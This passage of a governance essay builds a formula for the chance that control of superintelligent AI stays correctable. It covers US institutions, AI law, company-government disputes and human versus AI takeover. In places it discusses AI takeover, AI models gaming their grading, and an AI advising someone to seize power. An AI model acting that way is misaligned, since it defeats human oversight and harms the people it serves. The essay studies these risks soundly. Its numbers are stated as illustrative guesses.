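Narrower questions with earlier deadlines are probably more useful. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes 153 of them, including one with a forecast of a 3.5 per cent chance that a party would keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* reports that 11 of the 37 events the index tracked for 2025 and 2026 have happened. An estimator could revise r as each question about courts, Congress or the army is settled.

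### A decisive period between two elections

These forecasts all cover years, but who controls AI might be decided in much less time. Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher who estimated the risk of an AI-enabled coup, points out that this could happen between two elections. Voters might elect a president before AI can do AI research and not vote for president again until a few people already control superintelligence.

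How likely this is depends on how long the period lasts. Suppose the period is equally likely to begin at any point in the American electoral cycle.

| Length of the decisive period | Chance that it includes a presidential election | Chance that it includes a congressional election |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13% | 25% |
| 1 year | 25% | 50% |
| 2 years | 50% | 100% |
| 4 years | 100% | 100% |

These figures are slightly generous, because the winners take office about two months after the vote.

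When countries have reversed a decline in democracy, they have usually done so through elections. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed roughly 70 per cent of such declines in recent decades, mostly around the end of the first electoral cycle. The figure includes some incomplete recoveries. Poland changed its government in 2023 but remains less democratic than it was in 2015, and Zambia recovered after 2021 but then declined again.

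The 70 per cent can serve as a rough value for r if a presidential election falls within the decisive period. If none does, correction depends on judges, state governments and Congress, and an estimator might put r at 20 per cent. With elections every four years, r is then about 33 per cent for a decisive period of one year, 45 per cent for two years and 70 per cent for four. Slowing AI development would therefore make a government easier to correct, even if the laws governing it stayed the same.

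### What courts and legislators can see

Legislators and judges can correct only what they know about. On a scale from 0 to 4, V-Dem's rating of how likely Congress would be to investigate wrongdoing by the executive fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. Its rating of oversight by other bodies, such as auditors and prosecutors, fell from 3.2 to 1.4.

President Trump also dismissed inspectors general at at least 17 agencies. These officials investigate their own agencies, so they would be well placed to check whether a military AI puts the law above the president. By one estimate that Nord and colleagues cite, more than 300,000 people left the federal government in 2025. Some would have left anyway, but every departure removes someone who might have noticed and reported an abuse.

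Expertise is a separate problem. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, whose specialists advised it on science. A committee that wanted to know whether an AI had a secret loyalty would probably have to ask the agency using it or the company that built it. Federal agencies publish lists of how they use AI, but military and intelligence uses are largely exempt. Judges see only the cases that people bring, and the government can ask them to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

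Congress could create a new regulator to watch the government's AI, but the president might be able to dismiss its head. In Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court struck down legal protections against dismissal for the leaders of independent agencies. At least three in four experts surveyed by Bright Line Watch saw the decision as a threat to democracy. An inspector of government AI might be safer working for Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does.

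### What the law requires

Most AI law deals with accidents and with misuse by customers. Fewer provisions deal with concentrated power, and many of those exempt governments.

| Law or agreement | Main duties about accidents and misuse | What bears on concentrated power | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the largest models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights | Bans on social scoring and on most live facial recognition by police in public places | Military, defence and national security uses |
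| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Protection for whistleblowers, and plans for securing unreleased weights against insiders | Risks from lawful federal activity |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | A state office with its own staff to oversee developers | Governments' own use of AI |
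| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and an outside auditor | A board committee to read the auditors' reports | Governments' own use of AI |

The EU's AI Act also sets strict rules for AI used by courts or to influence elections. Its code of practice for the largest models names four risks that companies must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A company can assess all four without asking whether its chief executive could give the model a secret loyalty, although the code also tells companies to look for other risks to society.

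California's law comes closer to addressing that question. It requires a developer's plan to cover risks from the developer's own use of its models and to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders. That protection doesn't constrain a chief executive who can approve changes alone, because those changes would be authorised.

The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and training compute has become a poor guide to which models matter. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

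Passing a law also doesn't guarantee that it will be enforced. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 European policymakers, researchers and other specialists in two rounds in 2024. The risk to democracy that most worried them was concentration of power, which 55 per cent of first-round respondents chose. They broadly agreed that whether AI regulation lasts will depend more on enforcement than on its scope or technical details. They also thought that the policies they most wanted, such as more citizen participation, were among the less likely to happen. Only two of the 22 first-round respondents worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what companies think.

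Congress has not passed a comparable law for developers of the most capable models. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which puts the California and New York laws at some risk.

Older laws limit the American government more directly. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts the use of the army to enforce the law at home. A Defense Department directive requires commanders to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but the department can rewrite it. All these rules have relied on officers and officials who might refuse to break them. An army of machines would have to be trained to follow the same limits, and no federal statute requires that.

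### How Washington and the AI companies deal with each other

The February 2026 dispute over military use of Claude shows how one government responded when an AI company refused it. After Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

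Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate order against the company. Neither ruling settled who decides how the military may use AI. By September, relations had improved enough for Amodei to sign an agreement with Trump at the White House.

The dispute gives some support to both sides of the argument about state control. A private company was able to refuse the government, sue it and win at least a temporary order, which a laboratory owned by the Defense Department could not have done. But the military could still get advanced AI, because a competitor was ready to supply it. A company's refusal constrains the government only if its rivals also refuse or the law forbids what the government wants.

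The September agreement relies on the companies' cooperation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it. They promised internal controls, an independent auditor, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

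The accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later, and some of them would be useful as law. For example, an outside auditor could check who can alter a model's training. The committees would be less useful at Meta and SpaceX, which each have one shareholder who holds most of the votes and so chooses the directors who would sit on the committees. Alex Pascal, director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

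On 4 October, Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and that its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the office that manages the civil service. The group answers to the president and his chief of staff.

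Nothing suggests that the task force exists to help anyone seize power, and any government would want its intelligence, military and personnel chiefs to coordinate on AI. But AI loyal to one person would be most dangerous in the institutions they run, and everyone named to the task force works in the executive branch. The task force plans to consult consumers, religious organisations and companies. An estimator could raise d if the task force also had to report to Congress or included congressional appointees.

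Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses that their AI had found in cryptography. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies published a joint statement on 5 December that did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

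Secrecy is sensible while banks and governments still depend on the weak systems. It also leaves a few people at two companies and one spy agency with knowledge they could use to read other people's communications. This is a mild case of exclusive access, and more cases are likely as AI makes more discoveries that are too dangerous to publish. To judge how well the government handles them, an estimator should ask whether a court or a congressional committee also knows, and whether the secrecy has an end date.

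### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would replace much of this voluntary cooperation. The most advanced companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

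David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. The charge is plausible because rules that raise costs for everyone tend to protect the companies already ahead, and Anthropic can afford assessments that a start-up cannot. Most people qualified to write the rules have also worked for the large companies or depend on their cooperation.

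The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It would apply to companies with much stronger models than before, so it would slow the leader first and give its rivals time to catch up. If five generations of AI separated the first automated researchers from superintelligence, the waits would also add ten to fifteen months to the decisive period. A one-year period would become about two years, and the chance that it included a presidential election would rise from 25 to about 50 per cent.

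The argument about capture misses another danger, which is that a government able to block a company from training its next model can also favour loyal companies over critical ones. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic shows that this danger is more than theoretical. The law could reduce it by requiring the government to publish its reasons, apply the same technical test to every company and allow a quick appeal to a court. Without such limits, the plan could lower the risk of accidents but make a president more powerful.

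### Arrangements that other countries could accept

Even a perfectly accountable American government would answer only to Americans. Other countries would have to trust that its voters would never want to use superintelligence against them, and those with nuclear weapons might not be willing to wait and see. An arrangement they could accept would need to give them a share of the benefits, a way to check that nobody was cheating, and some say in major decisions.

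Governments have only begun to discuss anything like this. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to run a national project, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

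Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for AI risks backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A framework that included both powers would be more valuable than the Paris Call, but a year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, especially one that needs inspectors.

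Rugaber and colleagues report that the United States and China took one practical step during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, when they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel might stop an accident from starting a war, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow was meant to do, but it would give neither country control over the other's AI. Trump said afterwards that he had not wanted to do much with China "because we're leading".

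A joint international project would go much further. Several countries would build the most capable AI together, and none could direct it alone. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have suggested as a model Intelsat, a consortium that the United States founded with ten other countries in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes, but a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40 per cent. The United States accepted less control because it gained partners, money and customers for a system it wanted anyway.

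Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes share a valuable technology, but satellites did not threaten anyone's survival. Nuclear energy is a less encouraging precedent. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have created an international authority to own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and give up its veto over punishments before the Americans gave up their bombs. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. A country far ahead in AI would also be tempted to ask others to disarm first.

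A joint project would also share the main weakness of a national one, that no rival is left outside to check it. Splitting authority among its members could replace some of that check. For instance, each member could keep part of the computing power on its own territory, and training could require the consent of several governments. The members would then have the means and a motive to stop one another, as Madison wanted for the branches of government. But they might block one another so often that a country outside the project overtook them.

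### Force and AI in the same hands

Supporters of state control argue first that it is more legitimate. Decisions about what hundreds of millions of AI workers should do affect everyone, and nobody elected the people who run AI companies, while an elected government has at least some claim to make those decisions for its citizens. It also has courts, public budgets, records laws and regular elections, which give people ways to object that they don't have against a private company. Democracies have controlled nuclear weapons for eighty years without a general or a president using them to take over. These are strong reasons for someone who accepts the middle standard, because a company as accountable to the public as a good democracy would be something like a government.

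Opponents reply that the state already has the army, the police and the prisons. A company that wanted to rule a country would first have to acquire force, whereas a government that took over the best AI would have both. While force and AI are in separate hands, an illegitimate seizure of power usually needs cooperation between people in the government and people in the companies, and either group can refuse or go public. Combining them removes that obstacle. It also makes elections more dangerous, because the winner would inherit an AI workforce that voters may not have considered.

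Both arguments are partly right, but the evidence from 2025 weakens the first more than the second. A government's legitimacy comes from the checks on it, and in the United States Congress has become a much weaker check just as AI has become more powerful. This is a reason for regulation that keeps ownership of the AI separate from command of the army and lets courts and legislators inspect both, not for leaving control with companies whose heads nobody can dismiss. In the formula, such an arrangement would count as "rivals in balance", with governments and companies among the rivals.

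### Values of t for governments

The case for state control would be stronger if a government-led project had a clearly higher t than a lone company. The following estimates use the values of r from the election calculation, with a decisive period of one, two or four years.

| | w | d | r | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, pessimist | 10% | 40% | 33% | 22% |
| United States, middle estimate | 20% | 50% | 45% | 38% |
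| United States, optimist | 30% | 60% | 70% | 59% |
| China | 5% | 20% | 10% | 7% |

The pessimist expects a fast transition, a secretive executive and a Congress that would rather not know what the executive is doing. The optimist expects several years of warning, active judges and at least one change of president. The values for China are low because nobody outside the party can force its leaders to change course, and journalists and courts could seldom expose how those leaders used AI.

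Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so an estimator might give an 85 per cent chance that a government-led project would be American and a 15 per cent chance that it would be Chinese. With middle estimates of 38 per cent for the American government and 7 per cent for the Chinese, the middle estimate for government-led projects is 0.85 × 38 + 0.15 × 7, or about 33 per cent. That is close to the middle of the 20 to 50 per cent range for a leading AI company. On these figures, moving control from a company to a government changes the odds much less than keeping the courts independent or slowing the transition.

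These estimates count a government as correctable if its own citizens can correct it. A stricter reading of the middle standard would also require that people in other countries have a way to object. Under that reading, if one in four accountable American governments would share control on terms that other countries could accept, the middle estimate for the United States would fall from 38 to about 10 per cent.

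## Judging how a few people would use unchecked power

If a few people seize control of the most capable AI, voters and courts can do little to correct them, so uᵢ depends mainly on their character. No ruler in history has been completely secure, which makes this the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

A rough method is to divide possible rulers into malevolent people, who enjoy others' suffering or care nothing about it, and everyone else. Then

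u = (1 − m) × g + m × b

Here m is the share of malevolent people among those who seize power, g is the chance that a non-malevolent ruler meets the chosen standard, and b is the chance that a malevolent ruler does.

### Whether security would make rulers kinder

Seth Herd (2026) makes the most detailed argument for a high g in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. Herd imagines one person in sole control of an obedient superintelligence. He thinks the vast majority of people have more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that a little goodwill would be enough because helping everyone would cost such a ruler almost nothing. If AI made the world economy a thousand times as large as today's, giving each of 8 billion people $80,000 a year would take about 0.6 per cent of it.

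Herd also disputes the saying that power corrupts. Past rulers who lost power often lost their lives and families, so they had reasons to be cruel to anyone who threatened them. Herd argues that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nothing to fear, and expects security, honest advice and centuries of reflection to improve the average person. Scott Alexander makes a similar argument about brutality in his blog Astral Codex Ten, and adds that once humanity spreads to the stars, most people will live too far away for a dictator to reach.

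In an earlier online comment, Herd hoped that 90 to 99 per cent of humanity would eventually make the world vastly better if they had such power. In 2026 he gave the same range for the chance of a good or very good outcome if one powerful person gains lasting control. The newer figure is closer to u because it concerns the people likely to get power. He puts the chance that such a person is truly horrible at 1 to 10 per cent. But both 90 to 99 per cent figures describe the eventual result, and Herd thinks the transition could be bad. An estimate of the outcome after ten years should therefore be lower.

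In a written debate with Herd, a writer using the name cousin_it argues that people have usually suffered more when their rulers were less accountable. A ruler who didn't need his subjects' labour might treat them as the early United States treated Native Americans, whose labour it did not need either. Even a generous ruler could direct his generosity to new beings he liked better than people. A ruler who sincerely wanted to help might impose a religion or ideology, for instance by forcing gay people into conversion therapy.

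The two also disagree about advice. cousin_it expects rulers to want an AI that never contradicts them, and sees an early sign of this in the US government's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on military use of Claude. Herd answers that a superintelligence would not flatter anyone by accident, so the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked. He concedes in a footnote, though, that leaders tend to surround themselves with flatterers, double down on bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that these habits will lead them to ask for flattery.

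One reader of the debate also objected that comfort makes people complacent, because they often improve themselves only when something is wrong with their lives. The reader imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces no challenge unless he requests one. How he turned out would depend on his whims, and an adult with unlimited power might be no more predictable. Herd's forecast holds only if the ruler chooses to grow before he chooses something that stops him from growing.

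Another reader pointed out that many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might control what people read and believe in order to stay admired. Herd replied that the simplest way to win approval would be to give people what they want. He added that a ruler could instead have the AI make everyone think highly of him, and that this need not be very harmful in itself. Many people would consider controlling people's opinions this way one of the worst things a ruler could do, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a good outcome.

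### Evidence from past rulers

Leopold II of Belgium ruled two populations at once. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch. From 1885 to 1908 he also held the Congo as his personal property, and his agents there took hostages and mutilated people to force the population to collect rubber. cousin_it attributes the difference in treatment to the difference in power, and Herd attributes it to the profit from rubber. The case can't show which explanation is right, because Leopold had both more power and more to gain from cruelty in the Congo.

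Herd thinks incompetence and ignorance have killed far more people under dictators than malice has. In 1959 a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in later years. Mao ordered people to kill sparrows because they ate grain, and insects multiplied without sparrows to eat them. An honest superintelligence would have warned Khrushchev and Mao of these consequences.

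Better information helps only if the ruler is willing to act on it. In July 1959 Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed Peng, and the famine grew worse.

Herd also discusses Russian serfdom, where he thinks nobles exploited people mostly for money and seldom out of sadism. He says everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models, so this example adds little evidence. He also thinks sexual exploitation was probably common, and wealth would not remove that motive. One critic of the essay describes a bad person more generally as someone who will hurt others for some pleasure or profit, and abundance would remove only the profit motive.

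The closest historical match to Herd's ruler would be someone born into power with little risk of losing it. Herd looked briefly at such rulers and found that "a disturbing number" were callous, usually because their advisers encouraged them to ignore the poor. He replies that helping the poor was expensive then but would be trivially easy with superintelligence. This is a fair reply about poverty but is less reassuring about freedom, because a ruler who let people criticise him would still be giving up something he might value.

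In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson points to today's autocracies, where people have worse lives than in democracies and governments cooperate less with other countries. Their rulers still fear rivals and depend on workers, so they too are an imperfect guide to how people would use unchecked power.

### How selection changes the odds

Some people are more likely than others to seize power. If 1 per cent of people are malevolent and they are ten times as likely as others to seize power, they make up about 9 per cent of those who do. Out of every 10,000 people, the 100 malevolent ones count as much as 1,000 others, so their share is 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 9,900).

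| How many times likelier malevolent people are to seize power | Their share of those who do (m) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 30 | 23% |
| 100 | 50% |

Selection can favour malevolent people more than once. If they are three times as likely as others to reach the top of a company or government, and ten times as likely to seize power once there, they are thirty times as likely to do both. Herd accepts that malevolent people are overrepresented in powerful positions, although he estimates that they make up less than 1 per cent of humanity. Davidson expects people who seize power to be unusually psychopathic, narcissistic, sadistic or Machiavellian.

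The multiplier m should depend on how the seizure happens. A plot that takes years and needs violence would deter most decent people. But an ordinary person might drift into a coup one step at a time, so m would be lower for opportunists. A well-meaning person might also seize power after an AI advised him that somebody worse would otherwise do it.

Psychologists have studied narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, known as the "dark triad", at levels too mild for a clinical diagnosis. *Is the dark triad always detrimental to firm performance?* cites research finding that employees who score high on narcissism are more likely to become leaders. The evidence on psychopathy is more mixed. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* cites a meta-analysis in which psychopathy correlated with the number of leadership posts people had held, but not with how their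 peers rated them as informal leaders.

Staff with more psychopathic supervisors report more distress and exhaustion, as *When it's not safe to be me* notes. But people who score high on psychopathy can still have some empathy. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, another meta-analysis, found a correlation of −0.35 between psychopathy and sharing other people's feelings, so psychopathy scores account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in such empathy (0.35 squared).

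Most research on dark traits at work consists of one-off surveys in which people describe themselves, and *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?* finds that many of the results conflict. The leaders studied also have bosses, boards or customers who limit their power. Nobody has measured how much more likely people with dark traits are to seize a state, so the multiplier of ten is a guess.

### Experiments on power

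A simple game can remove one of the usual checks on a person's power, though no experiment can give someone absolute power. In the dictator game, one person divides some money with another, who has to accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the other person can reject it, and then neither gets anything. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior* reports that splits are less equal in the dictator game. In 2011, the legal scholar Christoph Engel pooled more than a hundred papers on the dictator game and found that dictators gave away 28 per cent on average and that 36 per cent of them gave nothing.

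That is a large share of people giving nothing to someone who cannot object. But players lose every dollar they give away, whereas the ruler Herd describes would hardly notice the cost. The game therefore probably understates how generous a very rich ruler would be.

The review *On power and its corrupting effects* cites a more direct test, published by Bendahan and colleagues in 2015. In their first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders decided how much to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more options were more likely to choose payments that increased their own pay but shrank the group's total. In a second experiment, with 240 participants, this behaviour was most common among leaders with both high power and high testosterone. Honest people behaved better at first, but power corrupted them too. These leaders had complete control over the payments,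 so fear of losing power is a poor explanation for their selfishness, which counts against Herd's view that insecurity causes most of the corruption.

The same review gives Herd some support. It reports that powerful people who might lose their position show an unhealthy heart response, which suggests that insecure power is stressful. But this is far from showing that security makes people kind. Some of the review's other biological evidence is unreliable. It repeats a finding from a study of 42 people that standing in a powerful pose raises testosterone and lowers a stress hormone, but a later experiment with 200 people found no effect on either hormone.

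In *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022) aroused people's desire for power without giving them power. They randomly assigned 140 people to watch 20 minutes of either the film *The Experiment* or a nature documentary. Each person then divided money with a girl in need, either while the experimenter recorded the amount or privately, by sealing it in an envelope. Arousing the desire for power could make people more generous, depending on whether someone was watching. If ambitious people give partly to improve their reputation, a ruler may stop being generous once he no longer cares what his subjects think.

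These experiments all lasted hours at most and involved small sums. They are reasonable evidence that people become more selfish when nobody can hold them to account, but almost no evidence about sadism or about how someone changes over decades of complete safety.

### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

Comparing an AI takeover with a human takeover does not change P, because an AI takeover lowers H in the formula. But the comparison matters for decisions that reduce one risk and increase the other, such as putting all AI development under one government. On AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson ranked coups second in importance among AI risks, after AI takeover. Importance includes how likely a risk is as well as how bad the outcome would be.

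Considering only how bad each outcome would be, he leaned towards seeing human takeover as worse than AI takeover in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which the organisation labels a rough research note. Evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, while developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour. He therefore expects the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average human does.

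A takeover is itself evidence about whoever carried it out, so comparing the average AI with the average human is a mistake. An AI that takes over has probably escaped its developers' attempts to align it, and a human who takes over is probably worse than most humans. Suppose moral character follows a bell curve on a scale where 100 is a saint. AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and only those below 40 seize power. The AIs that take over then average about 22, lower than the humans' average of about 35, because the AIs' values were more uncertain to begin with.

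Davidson thinks this picture makes AI takeover look worse than it would be. He argues that whether an AI seizes power depends more on its willingness to accept rules and correction than on its final goals, so developers might fail to teach it restraint but still teach it to value human happiness. An AI would also be less likely than a human to act out of sadism or revenge. He concedes that developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks, and that an AI whose main drive was to finish tasks efficiently might do little of value with the future.

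Critics answered that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good values, because a capable AI with almost any goal would behave well to earn its reward. AI systems also often learn goals nobody intended, and an AI with strange goals might wipe out humanity, which hardly any competent human wants. One reply was that a dictator like Hitler might kill most people if he no longer needed them and could replace them with machines he preferred. Other critics thought people could recover more easily from human rule, since rulers die and change their minds, although a ruler could ask his AI to make him immortal.

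The critics' point about training has become stronger since 2025, given Christiano's warning that models are learning to game their grading. That weakens Davidson's conclusion about AI, but his point about selection among humans still holds and should lower u.

### One ruler, ten or a hundred

Davidson gives 80,000 Hours several reasons to prefer shared power even if nobody involved is especially good. Selfish people who have to agree on common rules tend to settle on fairly ethical ones. Rulers who share power can also trade. If one cares about nature on Earth and another about using distant stars, both can have nearly everything they want, whereas either ruling alone might ignore the other's cause. Rulers who disagree also have to defend their ideas, which helps them notice moral mistakes. These reasons favour ten rulers over one, and they also favour a hundred over ten.

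Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that several rulers can contradict one another as equals, while a sole ruler may be surrounded by yes-men. It estimates that most of this benefit comes from going from one ruler to somewhere between ten and a hundred.

Larger groups of rulers can also pay for things that every member values slightly. Suppose each ruler values a dollar spent on everyone's welfare as much as one cent spent on his own projects. If they all agree to contribute a dollar, each gives up a dollar and gains one cent per member. Ten rulers would refuse, because each would gain only 10 cents, but in a group of more than a hundred, each would gain more than he gave.

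Some valuable ideas may have very few supporters. If one person in 10,000 has an important moral insight, a random group of ten has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a person, and a group of a hundred has about a 1 per cent chance. In Forethought's models, the best number of powerful people is between 10,000 and a million. Beyond that, the gains level off and the group becomes more likely to include somebody willing to destroy everything. The result depends heavily on guesses about how common each kind of person is.

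Sharing power among more people also protects against malevolence. If each of ten rulers independently has a 9 per cent chance of being malevolent, the chance that at least one is malevolent is about 60 per cent, but the chance that a majority are is about 1 in 10,000. In practice the risks are not independent, because plotters choose one another, and Forethought notes that a small group seizing power would probably have similar backgrounds. The group can also shrink. Of the seven full members of the Soviet Politburo in June 1924, only Stalin was still alive at the end of 1940. Four had been shot, one had killed himself and one had been assassinated.

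Herd agrees that a small cooperative group would be safer than one person if its members share a single AI that none of them can turn against the others. If rivals each had their own AI, he fears that the most ruthless might strike first. He would even prefer a sole ruler to giving everyone AI that can invent new weapons. cousin_it expects other people's AI to supply defences, such as cures for engineered viruses, and would rather spread the power. Both would prefer that nobody built AI this powerful that obeys particular people.

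Davidson also values competence, since a well-meaning ruler could make a catastrophic mistake, for example by mishandling another power's threats. A ruler who followed good AI advice could avoid many of these errors, so a willingness to be corrected is especially valuable. A group of a hundred people would have little advantage over a single ruler if they all deferred to one leader.

### Applying the three standards

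Herd's argument is persuasive under the low standard, which rules out atrocities and permanent tyranny. Few people want a massacre, and a secure ruler would have less reason to order one. If m is 9 per cent, g is 80 per cent and b is 20 per cent, then u is 0.91 × 80 + 0.09 × 20, or about 75 per cent.

Herd does not claim that anyone could correct the ruler he describes. To meet the middle standard, the people who seized power would have to give it up or accept real limits within ten years. This sometimes happens. Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship in April 1974, and the country held free elections a year later. But those officers needed public support, which rulers with an AI workforce would not need, so a 5 per cent chance seems generous enough.

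The high standard requires a very good long-run future. Herd expects that most people, after reflection, would rule in roughly the same way, making others free and happy but keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a reason to doubt this. People with very different values agree about goods such as health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. A ruler who already had them in abundance would choose between final goals, on which people agree less. If one in five of the rulers who meet the low standard also meets the high one, u is about 15 per cent.

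| | m | g, low standard | b, low standard | u, low | u, middle | u, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 50% | 60% | 10% | 35% | 1% | 2% |
| Middle estimate | 9% | 80% | 20% | 75% | 5% | 15% |
| Optimist | 5% | 94% | 20% | 90% | 10% | 45% |

The pessimist and the optimist are 55 points apart by the low standard but 9 points apart by the middle one, so agreeing on which standard they mean would settle much of their dispute. They would still disagree about whether a secure ruler would force his beliefs on people, and whether he would ever change his mind. When it becomes clearer who could seize control, an estimator can replace the general figures with evidence about those people, such as how they have treated critics and former colleagues who could do nothing for them.

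## Combining the parts into a probability and revising it

An estimator can calculate P once there is some evidence for each variable in the formula. The example below uses the middle standard and the same period as before, the ten years after AI can do all the work of AI research. The inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration. H, the chance that humans keep control, is 80 per cent, and u, the chance that people who seize control meet the standard, is 10 per cent for every holder.

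| Holder | p | s | t | Chance of meeting the standard | p × that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several rivals in balance | 50% | 5% | 60% | 57.5% | 28.8% |
| One government-led project | 35% | 20% | 35% | 30.0% | 10.5% |
| One company | 15% | 25% | 35% | 28.8% | 4.3% |
| Total | 100% | | | | 43.6% |

The fifth column is the part of the formula in square brackets, (1 − s) × t + s × u. For a government-led project it is 0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.30. The total of 43.6 per cent assumes that humans keep control, so the estimator multiplies it by 0.8 and gets about 35 per cent.

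The 60 per cent for rivals in balance could be a weighted average of two cases. The probability might be 70 per cent if the rivals are several American companies under one government, and 30 per cent if they are the United States and China in a standoff, with the first case three times as likely as the second.

The middle estimates from earlier sections also give about 35 per cent if t for rivals is again 60 per cent. Their value for H, 71 per cent, lowers the result, but their 77 per cent share for rivals in balance raises it by about as much. The match is a coincidence and doesn't make either calculation more reliable.

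The largest part of the other 65 per cent, roughly 35 points, is for futures in which the company or government that first held the AI stays in charge and nobody can correct it. Roughly 20 points are for futures in which humans lose control, and 10 are for futures in which people seize control of the AI and never accept correction.

### Changing one input at a time

| Change | P |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
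| t for rivals in balance falls from 60% to 30% | 23% |
| Every s doubles | 32% |
| u rises from 10% to 90% | 43% |
| H falls from 80% to 50% | 22% |

Doubling every s lowers P by only 3 points, because a seizure often replaces a holder who would have failed to meet the standard anyway. A government-led project has a 35 per cent chance of meeting the standard. A coup reduces that to 10 per cent, but this 25-point loss applies only in the futures where a coup happens. Even if every s quadrupled, which would make a seizure from a lone company certain, P would still be 25 per cent.

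A u of 90 per cent is hard to believe by the middle standard. It is the optimist's figure for the low standard, but someone who adopts the low standard should raise every t as well. If t is 90 per cent for rivals and 85 per cent for the other holders, and u is 75 per cent, P comes to 69 per cent, almost twice the original result, although only t and u have changed.

With these inputs, the standard of trust and the chance of AI takeover matter more than a doubling of the risk of seizure. The risk of seizure would matter more if the holders were trustworthy and seizures were likely. Suppose H is 95 per cent, every holder has a t of 80 per cent, and every s is 30 per cent. P is then 56 per cent. Doubling s lowers it to 36 per cent, while taking 30 points off H lowers it to 38. Preventing coups therefore raises P more in a country whose institutions work, because a coup there would replace holders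 who are more likely to be trustworthy.

### How multiplying steps goes wrong

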